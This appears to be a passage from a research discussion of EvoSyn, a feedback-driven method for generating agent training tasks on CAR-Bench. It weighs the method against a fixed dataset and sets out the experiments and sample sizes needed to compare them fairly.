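A fixed dataset built from a broader plan could contain the kinds of task that the static version lacked. EvoSyn's most useful discoveries on CAR-Bench were that the learner needed tasks with more writes and more reads. A developer who already knew this could include both properties in the plan from the start and divide the budget evenly among their values. The version of EvoSyn without feedback did not propose these two properties, so feedback may be valuable mainly for discovering what to vary. That discovery has to be made only once, and later datasets can use it without a loop.

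Training a second learner on the finished data would help test this. Suppose the airline runs the loop with one model and then trains a different model, with different weaknesses, on all the tasks at once. If the second model gains as much as the first, the loop has produced a better general dataset that the developer can reuse. If the second model gains much less, the tasks were useful because they matched the first model's weaknesses at the time.

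To compare the two methods at equal cost, researchers would have to add up the cost of every model call the loop made, including failed drafts and diagnostic rollouts, and spend the same amount on a varied fixed dataset. Both learners should then get the same amount of training, over several runs each. If success rates are near 70 percent and results are independent, the test would need about 670 tasks for a 5-point difference to reach two standard errors. Scoring both learners on the same tasks would usually reduce that number, but 50 tasks would still be far too few.
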